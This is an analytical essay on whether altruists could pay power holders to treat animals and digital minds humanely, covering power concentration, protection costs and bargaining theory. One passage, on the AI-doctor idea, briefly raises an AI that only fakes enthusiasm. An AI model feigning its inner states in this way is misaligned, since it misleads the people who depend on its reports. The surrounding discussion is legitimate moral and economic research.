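Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay lists concentrated power among the things that could block a great future reached through trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. In August 2025 a reader called OscarD questioned this reasoning in the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), their summary of the essay. If the members of a small group are chosen at random, the group is more likely to contain no altruists, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of them. A smaller group makes the altruists' share of power more variable without changing its average.

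In one world, 100 holders have equal power and one of them is an altruist. In another, one of those 100, picked at random, rules alone. The altruist's expected share of power is 1 percent in both. If trade is impossible, the altruist can protect only the beings on its own territory, so 1 percent of beings are certain to be safe in the first world, and there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are safe in the second. The expected share of beings protected is the same, so under these assumptions concentrating power does no harm.

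Suppose power holders can trade, and humane treatment costs 0.01 percent of a power holder's budget. When power is divided, the altruist has 1 percent of all resources and buys protection for everyone by spending a hundredth of its wealth. With a single ruler, there is still a 99 percent chance that the ruler is indifferent, and then no altruist has anything to offer in trade. On average, 100 percent of beings are protected when power is divided and 1 percent when there is a single ruler.

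OscarD made the same point mathematically. Trade makes the value of the future a concave function of the altruists' share of power, so each increase in the share adds less value than the one before. If altruists holding 10 percent of power is less than ten times as good as their holding 1 percent, then a guaranteed 1 percent is better than a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent. MacAskill replied that this was the argument the essay was meant to make.

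Dividing power helps more when protection costs less. If humane treatment took 2 percent of every budget, one altruist among 100 power holders could protect half the beings, 50 times the average under a single ruler. If it took half of every budget, the altruist could protect 2 percent of them, only twice that average.

Moorhouse, however, replies in the same discussion that he expects moral views on which good things have diminishing value to be more sensitive to bad things, and there may be particular ways of producing a great deal of bad. The expected amount of bad might then rise with the number of holders, much as the expected amount of good does. This is clearest when one holder can do harm far beyond its own territory. If a cruel holder can mistreat only the beings it controls, dividing power does not change the expected harm. With one cruel holder in 100, 1 percent of beings suffer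 for certain, instead of there being a 1 percent chance that they all do.

Moorhouse also suggested that having more traders might help even someone with linear preferences, by giving them more chances to find a good bargain. He said he hadn't thought this through.

### Power holders who are alike

All these figures are calculated as if power holders were picked at random from all of humanity. Forethought's author calls this a major limitation, because people who take power together usually have a lot in common. For example, if a group of employees at an AI company staged a coup, they would probably know one another and come from similar backgrounds. The author thinks the problem is less serious when power passes to a broad class of people, such as the owners of capital.

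Suppose one person in 100 is an altruist. A group of 100 people picked independently has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. But if the group consists of ten circles of ten, and everyone in a circle shares the same attitude to animals, there are only ten independent picks and the chance falls to about 10 percent. The average number of altruists is one in both cases, but the circles bunch them together, so there will usually be none and occasionally ten. A million copies of one AI system might likewise share the same values and amount to a single pick, even if each copy controlled its own resources.

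Power can also have few holders in a country with many voters. If the country settles everything by majority vote, citizens who care about hens may own no farms or servers to reform and have no public money to spend. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could also ban things it doesn't value much but a minority values highly. Altruists in that position would need something else to trade, such as the votes that the small party has in Ord's example.

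The way people gain power may also make altruists rarer among power holders than among the public. OscarD remarked that people who seek power have worse values on average, and Forethought's author thinks that many ways of concentrating power select for the wrong people. A person who hesitates to harm others is at a disadvantage in a coup. If altruists are a tenth as common among those who succeed as in the population, it takes ten times as many holders to have the same chance of including one. When p falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 holders include an altruist drops from 63 percent to under 10 percent. The altruists' share of the wealth also falls tenfold, and adding more holders chosen in the same way won't restore it.

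Similarity alone affects only how the altruists are bunched, so without trade it would not lower the average, whereas selection for ruthlessness lowers the average itself. Neither *The value of moral diversity* nor the forum discussion estimates how strong this selection is, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

Given enough time, selection could also work in the altruists' favour. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether impartial people might save and invest more, because money that grows can help more people later, and have more children for the same reason. If altruists' wealth grew by 5 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent, it would take about 120 years for the altruists' share to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't rely on this effect. The patient investors might be selfish or devoted to a bad cause, and the most important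 decisions might come too early for the difference in growth to matter.

### Whether a single ruler might come to care

The number of holders would matter much less if almost anyone with power would eventually become an altruist. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people believe something close to this. They think a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of reaching a near-best future, because the ruler, with superintelligent advisers, would work out what is good and then do it. If they are right, p in the formula would be so high that one holder would be enough.

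Moorhouse and MacAskill think this unlikely. A ruler might choose advisers who share the ruler's outlook, as politicians do now, and ask them only how to carry out a plan, not whether it is right. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them so strange that they refuse to learn them, or learn them and carry on as before. If there aren't any, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people to reach the same moral views through reflection. So even excellent advice might not make an indifferent ruler care about hens.

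A power holder may be more likely to change their mind if there are other holders. A lone dictator is likely to be surrounded by people and AI systems that depend on the dictator's favour and won't argue hard for different values. Holders of equal power can argue more freely because they don't depend on each other's favour. According to the Forethought paper, most of this benefit would probably come from going from one holder to between ten and 100, provided that the holders talk to each other and don't retreat into circles of their own admirers.

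A power holder with unusual values could also use AI labour to build the strongest case for those values and present it to the other holders. People without power could try this too, but they might lack the AI labour, fear offending those they depend on, or find that nobody with power takes them seriously. If an altruist persuaded an indifferent holder that programs on its servers can suffer, the holder might treat those programs well without being paid to, and keep doing so after the altruist's money ran out.

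The author thinks champions of rare values add little once there are about 10,000 power holders, because at least one holder would probably be a "superreflector". This is someone who has AI systems make the best case for every known set of values and invent millions of new ones. The author guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 holders would do this. A superreflector would come across the case for protecting animals and digital minds even if no holder already believed it, but the other holders would still have to be willing to listen.

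## What protection costs and how much of it must be bought

In the base example, humane treatment cost every holder 0.01 percent of their budget, as if all mistreatment cost the same to end. In practice the costs differ enormously. Stopping farmhands from kicking the pigs costs a farmer nothing, but giving up pigs would mean losing the whole business.

### Four kinds of mistreatment

Pointless cruelty, such as the kicking, earns the holder nothing. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from June 2024, Shulman discusses sadists who create chatbot characters and abuse them. If the company that owns the servers banned this, it would lose only those users' business. It might keep even that if the AI could play a suffering character without suffering, as an actor does. The main expense of preventing such cruelty is catching offenders.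 Shulman observes that people say nobody should wilfully torture animals but spend very little on policing it.

Other suffering is a by-product that serves no purpose. For example, pigs overheat in lorries parked in the sun, which a roof over the parking bay would prevent. The digital example comes from AI training, in which developers often reward a system for good behaviour and give it a negative reward for bad. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that negative rewards can affect behaviour much as electric shocks affect animals. If a different reward scheme produced an equally good system, switching would cost little more than the engineers' time. But they also say it is hard to tell pain from pleasure in current AI systems, so nobody knows whether switching would spare the system any suffering.

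Ending mistreatment costs more when the mistreatment makes the work cheaper or better. Cages let a farmer keep more hens in one shed. Shulman imagines small asteroid-mining robots built to suffer whenever they miss a speck of dust, because that makes them more convenient for their owner. Deleting old digital minds to make room for more productive ones is another example, if deletion harms them.

Finally, no reform can make some uses humane, so the holder has to give them up. An experiment on how animals respond to severe pain can't go ahead without the pain. Some people may want an AI companion that is genuinely sad when their lives go badly, and one that only acted sad wouldn't satisfy them. The most expensive case Shulman mentions is a rule against taking even the smallest chance of wronging today's AI systems. He thinks such a rule would ban AI research as we know it, because developers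 constantly start up copies of their models and destroy them straight afterwards.

Whether a practice can be reformed or must be ended depends partly on the buyer's moral views. Someone who objects only to pain can reform a pig farm, but someone who objects to killing has to close it. It also depends on technology. Bostrom and Shulman expect fewer excuses for harming digital minds than for harming animals, because designers may find it easier to build minds that do important work without suffering.

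### The break-even rule

The base example included the altruist's own farms and servers in the bill, so altruists could pay as long as c, the fraction of a budget that humane treatment uses up, was smaller than their share of all resources, here called a. If they pay only for other holders' reforms, the bill is c(1 − a) of all resources, so they can pay if

c ≤ a/(1 − a)

With one altruist among 1,000 equally rich holders, a is 0.001 and the limit is just over 0.1 percent. If c is 1 percent, the other 999 holders would need 999 units in total, about ten times the altruist's 100.

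Leaving out the altruists' own reforms barely changes the limit when they own 0.1 percent of everything, but would raise it from 20 to 25 percent if they owned a fifth.

Few altruists would spend all they have. If they spend only a tenth of it, the limit also falls to a tenth of its size, which is almost exactly the 0.01 percent in the base example. A yearly bill is harder to meet than a single bill of the same size. An altruist with 100 units that earn 5 percent a year can't pay 10 units a year out of income, and would run out of money after about 14 years. It could keep paying forever only if the bill were no more than 5 units a year, or about 0.005 percent of the other holders' wealth.

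A bill above the limit doesn't make the money useless, because the altruist can start with whatever is cheapest. Suppose the mistreatment in the world of 1,000 holders divides up like this:

| Mistreatment | Share of all mistreated beings | Cost of ending it, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless cruelty | 5% | 1 |
| Suffering as a by-product | 25% | 20 |
| Suffering that makes work cheaper or better | 50% | 300 |
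| Uses that have to stop | 20% | 2,000 |

Ending all the suffering would cost 2,321 units, about 23 times the altruist's fortune of 100. But 21 units would end the pointless cruelty and the by-product suffering, and the remaining 79 would end about a quarter of the suffering that makes work cheaper or better. This would protect 43 percent of the beings. Spending the same fraction of the required cost on every item would protect only 4 percent, and spending everything on the uses that have to stop would protect 1 percent.

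These percentages are not weighted by how much each animal suffers. A hen may spend her whole life in a cage, while a pig spends an hour in a hot lorry. An altruist who wanted to prevent the most suffering per unit might therefore pay for bigger cages before roofs, even if roofs protected more animals per unit.

### What c might be for animals

For farmed animals, c is the share of all spending that goes to a product, multiplied by the percentage that better conditions add to its cost. To take invented figures, suppose eggs from caged hens account for 0.2 percent of spending and keeping the hens out of cages adds a third to the cost. Then c is about 0.07 percent, and the lone altruist could pay with two-thirds of its fortune. If chicken meat accounts for 0.5 percent of spending and healthier, slower-growing breeds add 40 percent to the cost, c is 0.2 percent, which is twice what the altruist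 can afford.

So even a large increase in farmers' costs can be a small part of everyone's budget. These reforms are expensive for the altruist because it has so little money compared with everyone who eats eggs and chicken.

Shop prices are a poor guide to these costs. A shop may charge double for free-range eggs because the people who want them will pay it, even if the farmer's costs rose by much less. Those costs may also change over time. If half the extra cost is repayments on a loan for a new barn, the altruist's yearly bill could halve once the farmer pays off the loan, until the barn needs replacing.

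The cost of replacing animal products altogether includes the loss to people who like eating them, as well as any change in production costs. The replacement food might cost less, since beans are cheaper to produce than beef. But if the average holder would give up 1 percent of its budget to go on eating meat, c is 1 percent even when the substitutes cost no more than meat, and the altruist would need ten times its fortune. A substitute that people liked just as much, at the same price, would bring c close to zero.

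### How many digital minds, and at what price

The cost of protecting digital minds depends on how many there are. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimates their number in two ways. He counts AI systems with enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. These systems are candidates for moral concern, but he leaves open whether they feel anything.

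For one estimate, he goes through the possible uses of digital minds and guesses how many people would adopt each. The median is about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, but the range is very wide, with an upper end of more than 2 billion in 2030 and 20 billion in 2035. He bases his other estimate on the supply of AI chips. If that supply grows moderately and 0.01 percent of the chips' computing power goes to digital minds, there would be about 44 million in 2030 and 530 million in 2035.

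The price per mind is at least as uncertain. In the server case, the gentler training method cost $50,000 a year for a million programs, or five cents each. At that price, protecting 250 million minds would cost $12.5 million a year, and protecting 20 billion would cost $1 billion. At $50 each, the yearly totals would be $12.5 billion and $1 trillion.

The number of digital minds may overstate the cost of protecting them if good treatment costs something only while a mind is running. Shiller expects the most numerous kinds in the median case to be personable consumer products, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. He supposes that a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week. At that rate, 28 virtual friends together run for as many hours as one mind that runs continuously.

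Shulman and Bostrom expect a good life to cost far less for a digital mind than for a human. Hardware should get cheaper, a virtual house costs less than a real one, and software doesn't fall ill or grow old. In one case they consider, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. Designers could also leave out much of the pain that animals evolved to feel.

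A life can be cheap by human standards and still be expensive to improve relative to the owner's budget. If a mind costs $1 a year to run and treating it well costs another 50 cents, good treatment raises the owner's running costs by half. An extra 50 cents per mind might be trivial to someone with one digital friend, but not to a company that employs billions of digital workers.

One measure is to store the state of the most advanced AI systems when they are shut down, so that someone could later revive them and give them better lives. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of the budget for running an AI on this might be reasonable. Paying for all of this storage would take the lone altruist's entire fortune if every holder spent its whole budget on running AI, and a tenth of that fortune if every holder spent a tenth of its budget that way. Companies might pay for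 some of the storage, because the records could also help with safety work and with repeating old experiments.

Several of their other proposals have costs that don't rise with the number of minds. They want the largest AI organisations to make someone responsible for representing the interests of digital minds, perhaps as only part of their job at first. The salary is the same whether the company runs a thousand copies or a billion. They also suggest a small trial in a real product, such as a system designed to usually get better outcomes than it expects. They admit that the philosophical grounds might be questionable, but think the trial would set a precedent.

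Shulman told 80,000 Hours that, to get the most protection for the least sacrifice, he would look to research on how AI models work, done outside the companies that sell them. Such research wouldn't protect any mind by itself, but it could show which systems need protecting, so that altruists didn't waste money on the others. A company might also avoid the cost of protection by not building minds at all. Shiller thinks specialised tools with little personality or agency might do most of the cognitive work, in which case an altruist could pay the developer to build a tool instead of a mind.

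### Growth and the size of the bill

A richer world may be no better able to pay for protection. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer and the cost of protection also grows a hundredfold, a and c stay the same. Over the past century the number of mistreated animals has risen along with human wealth. According to Forethought, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals.

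Growth does help if people's demand for a product levels off. Someone a hundred times richer won't eat a hundred times as many eggs. If egg production tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, the cost of cage-free eggs in the invented example would fall from 0.07 percent of budgets to 0.002 percent.

Shiller expects a similar difference among digital minds. The number of virtual friends and other social AIs probably depends on how many humans there are, but the number of digital office workers, or of minds living in simulations, may not. These last two kinds contribute most to his average, because in a few unlikely scenarios there are enormous numbers of them. In an economy that ran on digital workers, the cost of protecting them could grow as fast as output.

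Shulman and Bostrom point to one way to limit the cost of protecting digital minds. They ask what societies would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes, and suggest that one answer would be to make parents set aside enough money for a child's needs before creating it. A similar law would make the creators of digital minds pay for those minds' needs in advance. But someone would have to persuade indifferent holders of power to accept the law, and this would cost the most where the creators' profits depended on not paying.

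### How much altruists have to spend

Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year out of an estimated income of $800 billion. If all those gifts went to unrepresented beings, the break-even limit among billionaires would be over 6 percent, far above any figure for c considered so far except the running costs of some digital workers. But the gifts include donations to hospitals, universities and churches, which don't protect these beings, so the relevant share is smaller, possibly much smaller.

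The share of the billionaires' giving that would need to go to animals is easier to work out. If good treatment cost 0.01 percent of the billionaires' own income, that would be $80 million a year, or 0.16 percent of what they give. At 0.1 percent it would be $800 million, or 1.6 percent of their giving, and at 1 percent it would be $8 billion, or 16 percent.

But billionaires are only a small part of the economy. If the whole world spends about $100 trillion a year, the same three values of c come to $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Those amounts are one fifth, two times and 20 times what billionaires give to all causes. Smaller donors would add to the total given, but they too give to many other causes.

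People might not give away a larger share of their money as they get richer. Forethought reports very little correlation today between people's wealth and the share of it they give to charity, and says the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. If that pattern continued, altruistic giving would grow only as fast as the economy.

Taxes could raise more than charity, since, as Shulman points out, people donate a much smaller share of their income than they vote to have collected in taxes. A majority who each cared a little might support public spending on protection that few of them would pay for privately, or might ban the worst treatment. Shulman cites a poll by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, in which about 84 percent of respondents said AIs should be subservient to humanity, but about 75 percent said AIs should not be tortured. If those answers reflect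 how people would vote, altruists might not have to pay to end pointless cruelty towards digital minds. But the poll gives little reason to expect voters to support reforms that would make digital workers more expensive.

### Altruists who would rather create happy lives

Altruists who would rather create new happy lives leave less money for protection. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many moral views that value creating good lives, filling the future with extremely happy digital minds would be an immense opportunity, and missing it would be a catastrophe. People who see strong reasons to prevent lives that are not worth living, but no duty to create good ones, are much more likely to spend their money on protection.

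Another view requires the total wellbeing of the future to be above zero. Someone who holds it could respond to a billion suffering programs by creating enough happy ones to outweigh them. Since happy digital minds may be very cheap to create, this could cost less than paying the owner to stop, but the suffering programs would be no better off.

An altruist with a linear preference for happy lives always wants more of them, so it will pay for protection only when that does more good per unit of resources than creating happy lives. In the base example, one unit protects the beings on 10,000 units of other people's resources, but when c is 1 percent it protects those on only 100. Suppose an altruist thinks that filling one unit with happy lives is as good as protecting the beings on 1,000 units. It will pay up to 0.1 percent for protection and no more, however rich it becomes.

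This makes *a* smaller than the total wealth of people who care about animals or digital minds. If these people own 1 percent of everything, but nine-tenths of that belongs to those who would rather create new lives, only 0.1 percent is available for protection.

### Whether a rich civilisation would notice the cost

Shulman's interview and his papers with Bostrom contain most of an argument that treating animals and digital minds well would add little to a very large civilisation's costs. A tiny part of the resources such a civilisation could reach would be enough to give all existing humans a very high standard of living. Much of the rest is in galaxies that nobody alive today would visit, so people would have little selfish reason to mistreat anyone there.

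Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources. Humans could take everything, digital minds that are very good at turning resources into wellbeing could take everything, or those minds could take 99.99 percent and leave 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third division is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may also be more than 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything. They add that humanity can thrive without creating terribly bad lives, so a compromise should include measures to prevent such lives, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

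Treating AIs well might even take no extra money if they are designed well. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, describes an AI doctor trained to be delighted to help patients, so that nobody has to force it to work. Shulman calls this idea incomplete because developers might create suffering systems while learning how to build happy ones, or end up with an AI that only fakes enthusiasm. But he also thinks that abundant AI labour could help turn the public's weak goodwill towards animals and AIs into real protection, partly through better law enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer for abuse, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search.

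The main reply is that competition may reward those who skip even a small cost. Shulman himself says that competitive pressure could make it hard for AI developers to avoid anything ethically questionable. He and Bostrom also warn that if digital minds were mass-produced until their wages only just covered their running costs, those wages might not keep humans or older digital minds alive. An employer in such a market might have no profit to spend on better treatment. Concern for the victims is also not always enough to prevent abuse. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, notes that factory farming arose even though people thought animals deserved moral concern, and warns that the same could happen to digital minds through "convenience, cost, opacity, and wilful blindness".

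A competitor's advantage from not paying for humane treatment depends on c. Suppose two equally rich holders reinvest everything and grow by 5 percent a year, until one starts spending 1 percent of its wealth each year on humane treatment and so grows by only 4 percent. After 100 years, the other will be 2.6 times as rich. If humane treatment takes only 0.01 percent, the gap after 100 years is about 1 percent. An altruist can make up the difference by paying the humane holder, but then the altruist's own fortune grows more slowly or shrinks.

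Bostrom and Shulman argue that the most ethical organisations and countries shouldn't take on burdens so heavy that they fall behind, and that joint action would be better. If every holder adopted humane methods at once, all of them would pay but none would lose ground to the others. A holder who stayed out could still gain a great deal. If 999 of 1,000 equal holders each spent 1 percent of their wealth a year on humane treatment, the one that didn't would go from owning a thousandth of everything to owning about a tenth after 500 years. If the others spent only 0.01 percent a year, it would end up just 5 percent richer than each of them.

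## What indifferent holders would charge

The argument's fifth premise is that an indifferent holder will sell good treatment for about what it costs to provide. Competition normally keeps prices close to costs, because if one farmer asks too much for eggs, shoppers go to another. But an altruist who wants better lives for the hens on a particular farm must buy from that farm's owner. Each holder is the only seller of good treatment for its own beings, so it may be able to charge far more than the lowest price it would accept.

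### How buyer and seller divide the gain

In the base example, an altruist who divides its 100 units evenly can pay each of the 999 indifferent holders up to about 0.1 units for humane treatment that costs the holder 0.01. The two then have a gain of 0.09 units to split. A holder who knows this has little reason to settle for 0.011, just above cost.

Economists often predict the price with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. At a price P, the altruist gains 0.1 − P and the holder gains P − 0.01, so the product is

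(0.1 − P) × (P − 0.01)

At a price of 0.02, the product of the two sides' gains is 0.0008. It peaks at about 0.002 when the price is 0.055, where each side gains 0.045. The altruist then pays about 55 units in total instead of 10.

Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the two sides leave no gain unclaimed, they do equally well if their positions are the same, the outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and removing an option they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

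Real bargainers are often unequal. If α is the seller's share of the bargaining power, C the seller's cost and V the most the buyer would pay, a more general version of the rule gives

P = (1 − α)C + αV

With a tenth of the power, the holders would charge 19 units in total, and with nine-tenths they would charge 91. The economist Bård Harstad uses this formula for the price of a tropical forest. In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2013), he notes that it also describes two sides who take turns making offers, and that a difference in patience then changes how much power each has. An altruist who can't bear to leave hens in cages during the talks may have to pay more than one who can wait because they care as much about hens a century from now as about today's.

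Making humane treatment cheaper therefore lowers the altruist's bill by less than one might expect. If the cost fell from 0.01 units to nothing, an equal split would still put the price at 0.05, and the bill would fall only from 55 units to 50. If the cost rose to 0.09, the price would be 0.095, only slightly above cost, because there would be little surplus left to divide.

The price also depends on what else the altruist could do with its money. Suppose it would pay up to 0.02 units to protect any one holder's beings, and above that would rather fill distant space with happy lives. If the altruist and each holder split the gains from the deal equally, the price is 0.015 units per holder, or 15 units in total. An altruist with no other use for its money is worse off, because the last few holders to sell can demand everything it has left.

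Dividing the gain doesn't by itself prevent a deal, since neither side has to accept a price that leaves it worse off. At a price of 55 units, the altruist in the base example still protects everyone, but has 45 units left to bid for distant space instead of 90.

Sellers do compete if the altruist can't afford to pay them all and doesn't mind which beings it protects. Harstad considers a buyer who needs only one of two forests and can go to the second owner if talks with the first fail. Having this second option changes α in the formula to α². With equal bargaining power, the price in the base example would fall from 0.055 to about 0.033. The altruist gets this discount only because it is willing to leave some beings unprotected.

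### When only complete abolition will do

Suppose the altruist has made deals with 998 holders at cost and the last one refuses. If each being counts separately, the altruist has still achieved nearly everything it wanted, because the last holder controls only a thousandth of the beings and can spoil only its own deal.

If the altruist values only complete abolition, every holder has a veto. After paying 998 holders 0.01 units each, the altruist has about 90 units left and has bought nothing it values. The last holder can then ask for almost all 90. Since every holder would like to be last, they may all delay, and an altruist that foresees this may never start.

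An altruist may need every signature for practical reasons, even though few people would call freeing 99.9 percent of caged hens worthless. If 998 holders close their cages and the last one opens enough new ones to supply everybody with eggs, the altruist has only changed where hens are caged. Harstad mentions the same danger with forests, where protecting one part can lead to more logging in another. Digital minds could be especially hard to protect by buying signatures, because a single holder could copy the software and run as many minds as the others had given up.

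Buyers of land often face this problem. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) describes how the Colombian government needed the consent of hundreds of separate owners to assemble land for housing and infrastructure, and many of them demanded a disproportionate share of the gain. *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2016) points to similar trouble for companies that must license many patents to make a new smartphone or drug. The problem is also called the anticommons, where so many owners can block the use of something that it goes to waste. Kominers and Weyl refer readers to Michael Heller's book *The Gridlock Economy* (2008) for more examples.

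The sellers can hurt themselves too, as the economist Augustin Cournot recognised in 1838. Suppose the sellers have no costs and know only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. A single owner of everything would do best to ask for 50, and would sell half the time. If nine people each own an essential part and set their own prices, each will ask for 10. The total is then 90, and they sell only one time in ten. Together they earn 9 units on average, while the single owner would have earned 25. With 999 owners, there is a sale one time in a thousand.

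Kominers and Weyl use groups of sellers to show that having more sellers to choose from may or may not help. Suppose there are ten countries with ten farms each, and each farmer has a 50 percent chance of accepting the altruist's offer. An altruist who wants one model farm in every country has a 99 percent chance of success. One who wants every farm to change in a single country, no matter which, has a 1 percent chance. As the numbers of countries and farms per country grow together, the first altruist becomes almost certain to succeed and the second almost certain to fail.

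### What the sellers know and the buyer doesn't

All these prices assume that the altruist knows what humane treatment costs each holder. But a farmer knows much better than an outsider whether the farm could manage without cages. Suppose humane treatment costs half the holders 0.005 units and the other half 0.015. The average is still 0.01, but a holder with the lower cost can pretend to have the higher one. If the altruist can't tell them apart, it can either pay everyone 0.015, for a total of 15 units, or offer 0.005 and protect only about half the beings.

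*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyzes trade between one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. If it isn't certain that a sale would benefit both, no procedure that they join voluntarily and that gives them no reason to lie can ensure that they trade whenever a sale would benefit both, unless an outsider puts in money.

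For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 units. Half the time, a sale would benefit both. But even under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.025 above the seller's, which happens about 28 percent of the time. The missed deals would mostly have brought little benefit, so only about 16 percent of the total possible benefit is lost.

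The result doesn't apply if everyone knows that the altruist values protection at more than any holder's possible cost. In the example with costs of 0.005 and 0.015, an altruist willing to pay up to 0.1 can offer every holder 0.015, and all of them will accept. The altruist overpays by 5 units because it doesn't know each holder's cost, but no beings are left unprotected. Trade fails when some holders might need more than the altruist would pay.

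Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption and consider goods that people want more of as they get richer. They find that perfectly efficient trade is sometimes possible, for instance when people's preferences don't depend too strongly on what only they know. A later version of the paper cites many studies in which trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

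Large numbers have the opposite effect when everyone has to agree. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that any member of a group can veto. Each member privately knows how much they would gain or lose, and these amounts are independent across members. As the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile change falls towards zero. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the change would be worthwhile.

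In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain that people who would lose from a change exaggerate their losses to get more compensation, and people who would gain understate their gains to pay less. Only the fear of wrecking a deal they want restrains them, and that fear fades in a large group because one person's claim hardly affects the decision. Lehrer and Neeman reach a similar conclusion even when neighbours know a lot about each other, provided the procedure treats everyone alike and considers only the overall spread of their claims.

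American oil fields are an example of how long bargaining among many owners can take. Experts broadly agreed that it was efficient for the owners of the land above a field to run it as a single unit. Petroleum was discovered in the United States in 1859, yet in 1975 as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent of those in Texas were still not fully unified. The owners of the other fields had reached agreement, so such bargaining can succeed.

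The two results about large groups matter a great deal to an altruist who needs all the holders to agree, but they don't prevent an altruist who values each being separately from making 999 separate deals.

### Why a buyer might wait while the good disappears

In Harstad's model, a sale can fail even with one buyer, one seller and no private information. The model concerns what he calls conservation goods, which the buyer wants to preserve rather than use. For example, a foreign government that wants a tropical forest left standing has what it wants as long as the owner doesn't cut the trees down.

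Suppose the owner would gain 10 units by cutting the forest, the foreign government would lose 30, and the price of protecting the forest for good is 20. With only one chance to make a deal, the government would pay, because the owner would otherwise cut. But if they could make the deal in any year, an owner who expected to be paid soon would leave the trees standing, so the government could put off paying. If it never meant to pay, the owner would cut, and the government would wish it had paid.

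The only stable outcome in Harstad's model leaves both decisions to chance. Each year, the buyer pays with a probability b that makes the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting. If the buyer doesn't pay, the owner cuts with a probability c that makes the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting. If E is the buyer's loss from cutting and δ is what a unit received next year is worth today, these probabilities are

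b = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

c = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP)

With δ at 0.95, the buyer has about a 5 percent chance of paying each year, and the owner of an unsold forest has about a 9 percent chance of cutting it. The buyer eventually saves the forest 38 percent of the time and the owner cuts it down the other 62 percent, although both would have been better off with a sale at the start. If the forest can be divided, the yearly figures can instead describe the fractions that the buyer protects and the owner cuts.

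The forest can be less likely to survive when the buyer cares more about it. If the buyer's loss from cutting is 90 units instead of 30 and the two sides split the gain equally, the price rises to 50. The forest's chance of survival then falls to 18 percent, because the owner is slower to cut but the buyer is much slower to pay. With the original loss of 30, lowering the price from 20 to 12 raises the chance of survival to 92 percent.

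Harstad compares this to the legend of the Sibylline books. A woman offered nine books of prophecy to the last king of Rome, who refused her price. She burned three and asked the same price for the other six, and when he refused again she burned three more. He then paid the full price for the last three. Harstad also cites a newspaper report from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

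The model fits some unrepresented beings better than others. If a company stores old digital minds and might delete them, an altruist has a reason to put off paying, because the minds are preserved for free until the company deletes them. Nobody can undo the deletion. Caged hens are already suffering, so an altruist who delays gets nothing for free. In Harstad's terms, protecting them is more like buying an ordinary good, which people buy at once if they value it above its price. Cages can also be opened later, though too late for the hens that die in the meantime.

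In the model, owners also gain by making logging more profitable, for instance by building roads to the forest. Sellers of good treatment might likewise invest in mistreatment to raise their price.

### Fixed prices and outright purchase

An altruist could avoid haggling by announcing a single price and refusing to negotiate. If it offers each holder 0.011 units and they all believe it won't raise the offer, each has to choose between gaining 0.001 units and gaining nothing. The total is then about 11 units. A low fixed price would also solve Harstad's problem. At any price below about 10.5 units, the forest's owner would rather cut now than wait a year to be paid, so the buyer pays immediately.

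Holders may doubt that the altruist would refuse to pay more, because if one of them rejects the offer, the altruist still has 89 units and would gladly pay that holder 0.02. To make its refusal credible, the altruist could promise that if it ever pays one holder more, it will pay all the others the same. Giving one holder an extra 0.01 units would then cost it about 10 units in total. Forethought suggests that parties to a deal could also commit themselves by giving control to AI systems that carry out a policy even after their owner wants to abandon it. But holders could use such systems too, and no deal would be possible if the altruist's system would pay at most 0.011 and a holder's would accept no less than 0.09.

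A fixed price also has to suit holders with different costs. If humane treatment costs a few holders much more than the rest, the altruist must either overpay the others or leave those few out. Leaving them out makes sense if each being counts separately. If one holder in 20 turned down a price of 0.011, the altruist would still protect about 95 percent of the beings.

Buying the animals or servers outright removes the need to check how the seller treats them, but it usually costs far more. Suppose farms and servers make up 5 of each holder's 100 units. The altruist's entire fortune would buy out 20 holders, while a tenth of it would cover the cost of humane treatment by all of them. The altruist could recover most of the price by reselling the farms on condition that the new owners treat the animals well, but would then have to check that they did. A seller might also use the money to buy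 more hens. A seller of digital minds might keep a copy, so the altruist would need to buy every copy and the right to make more.

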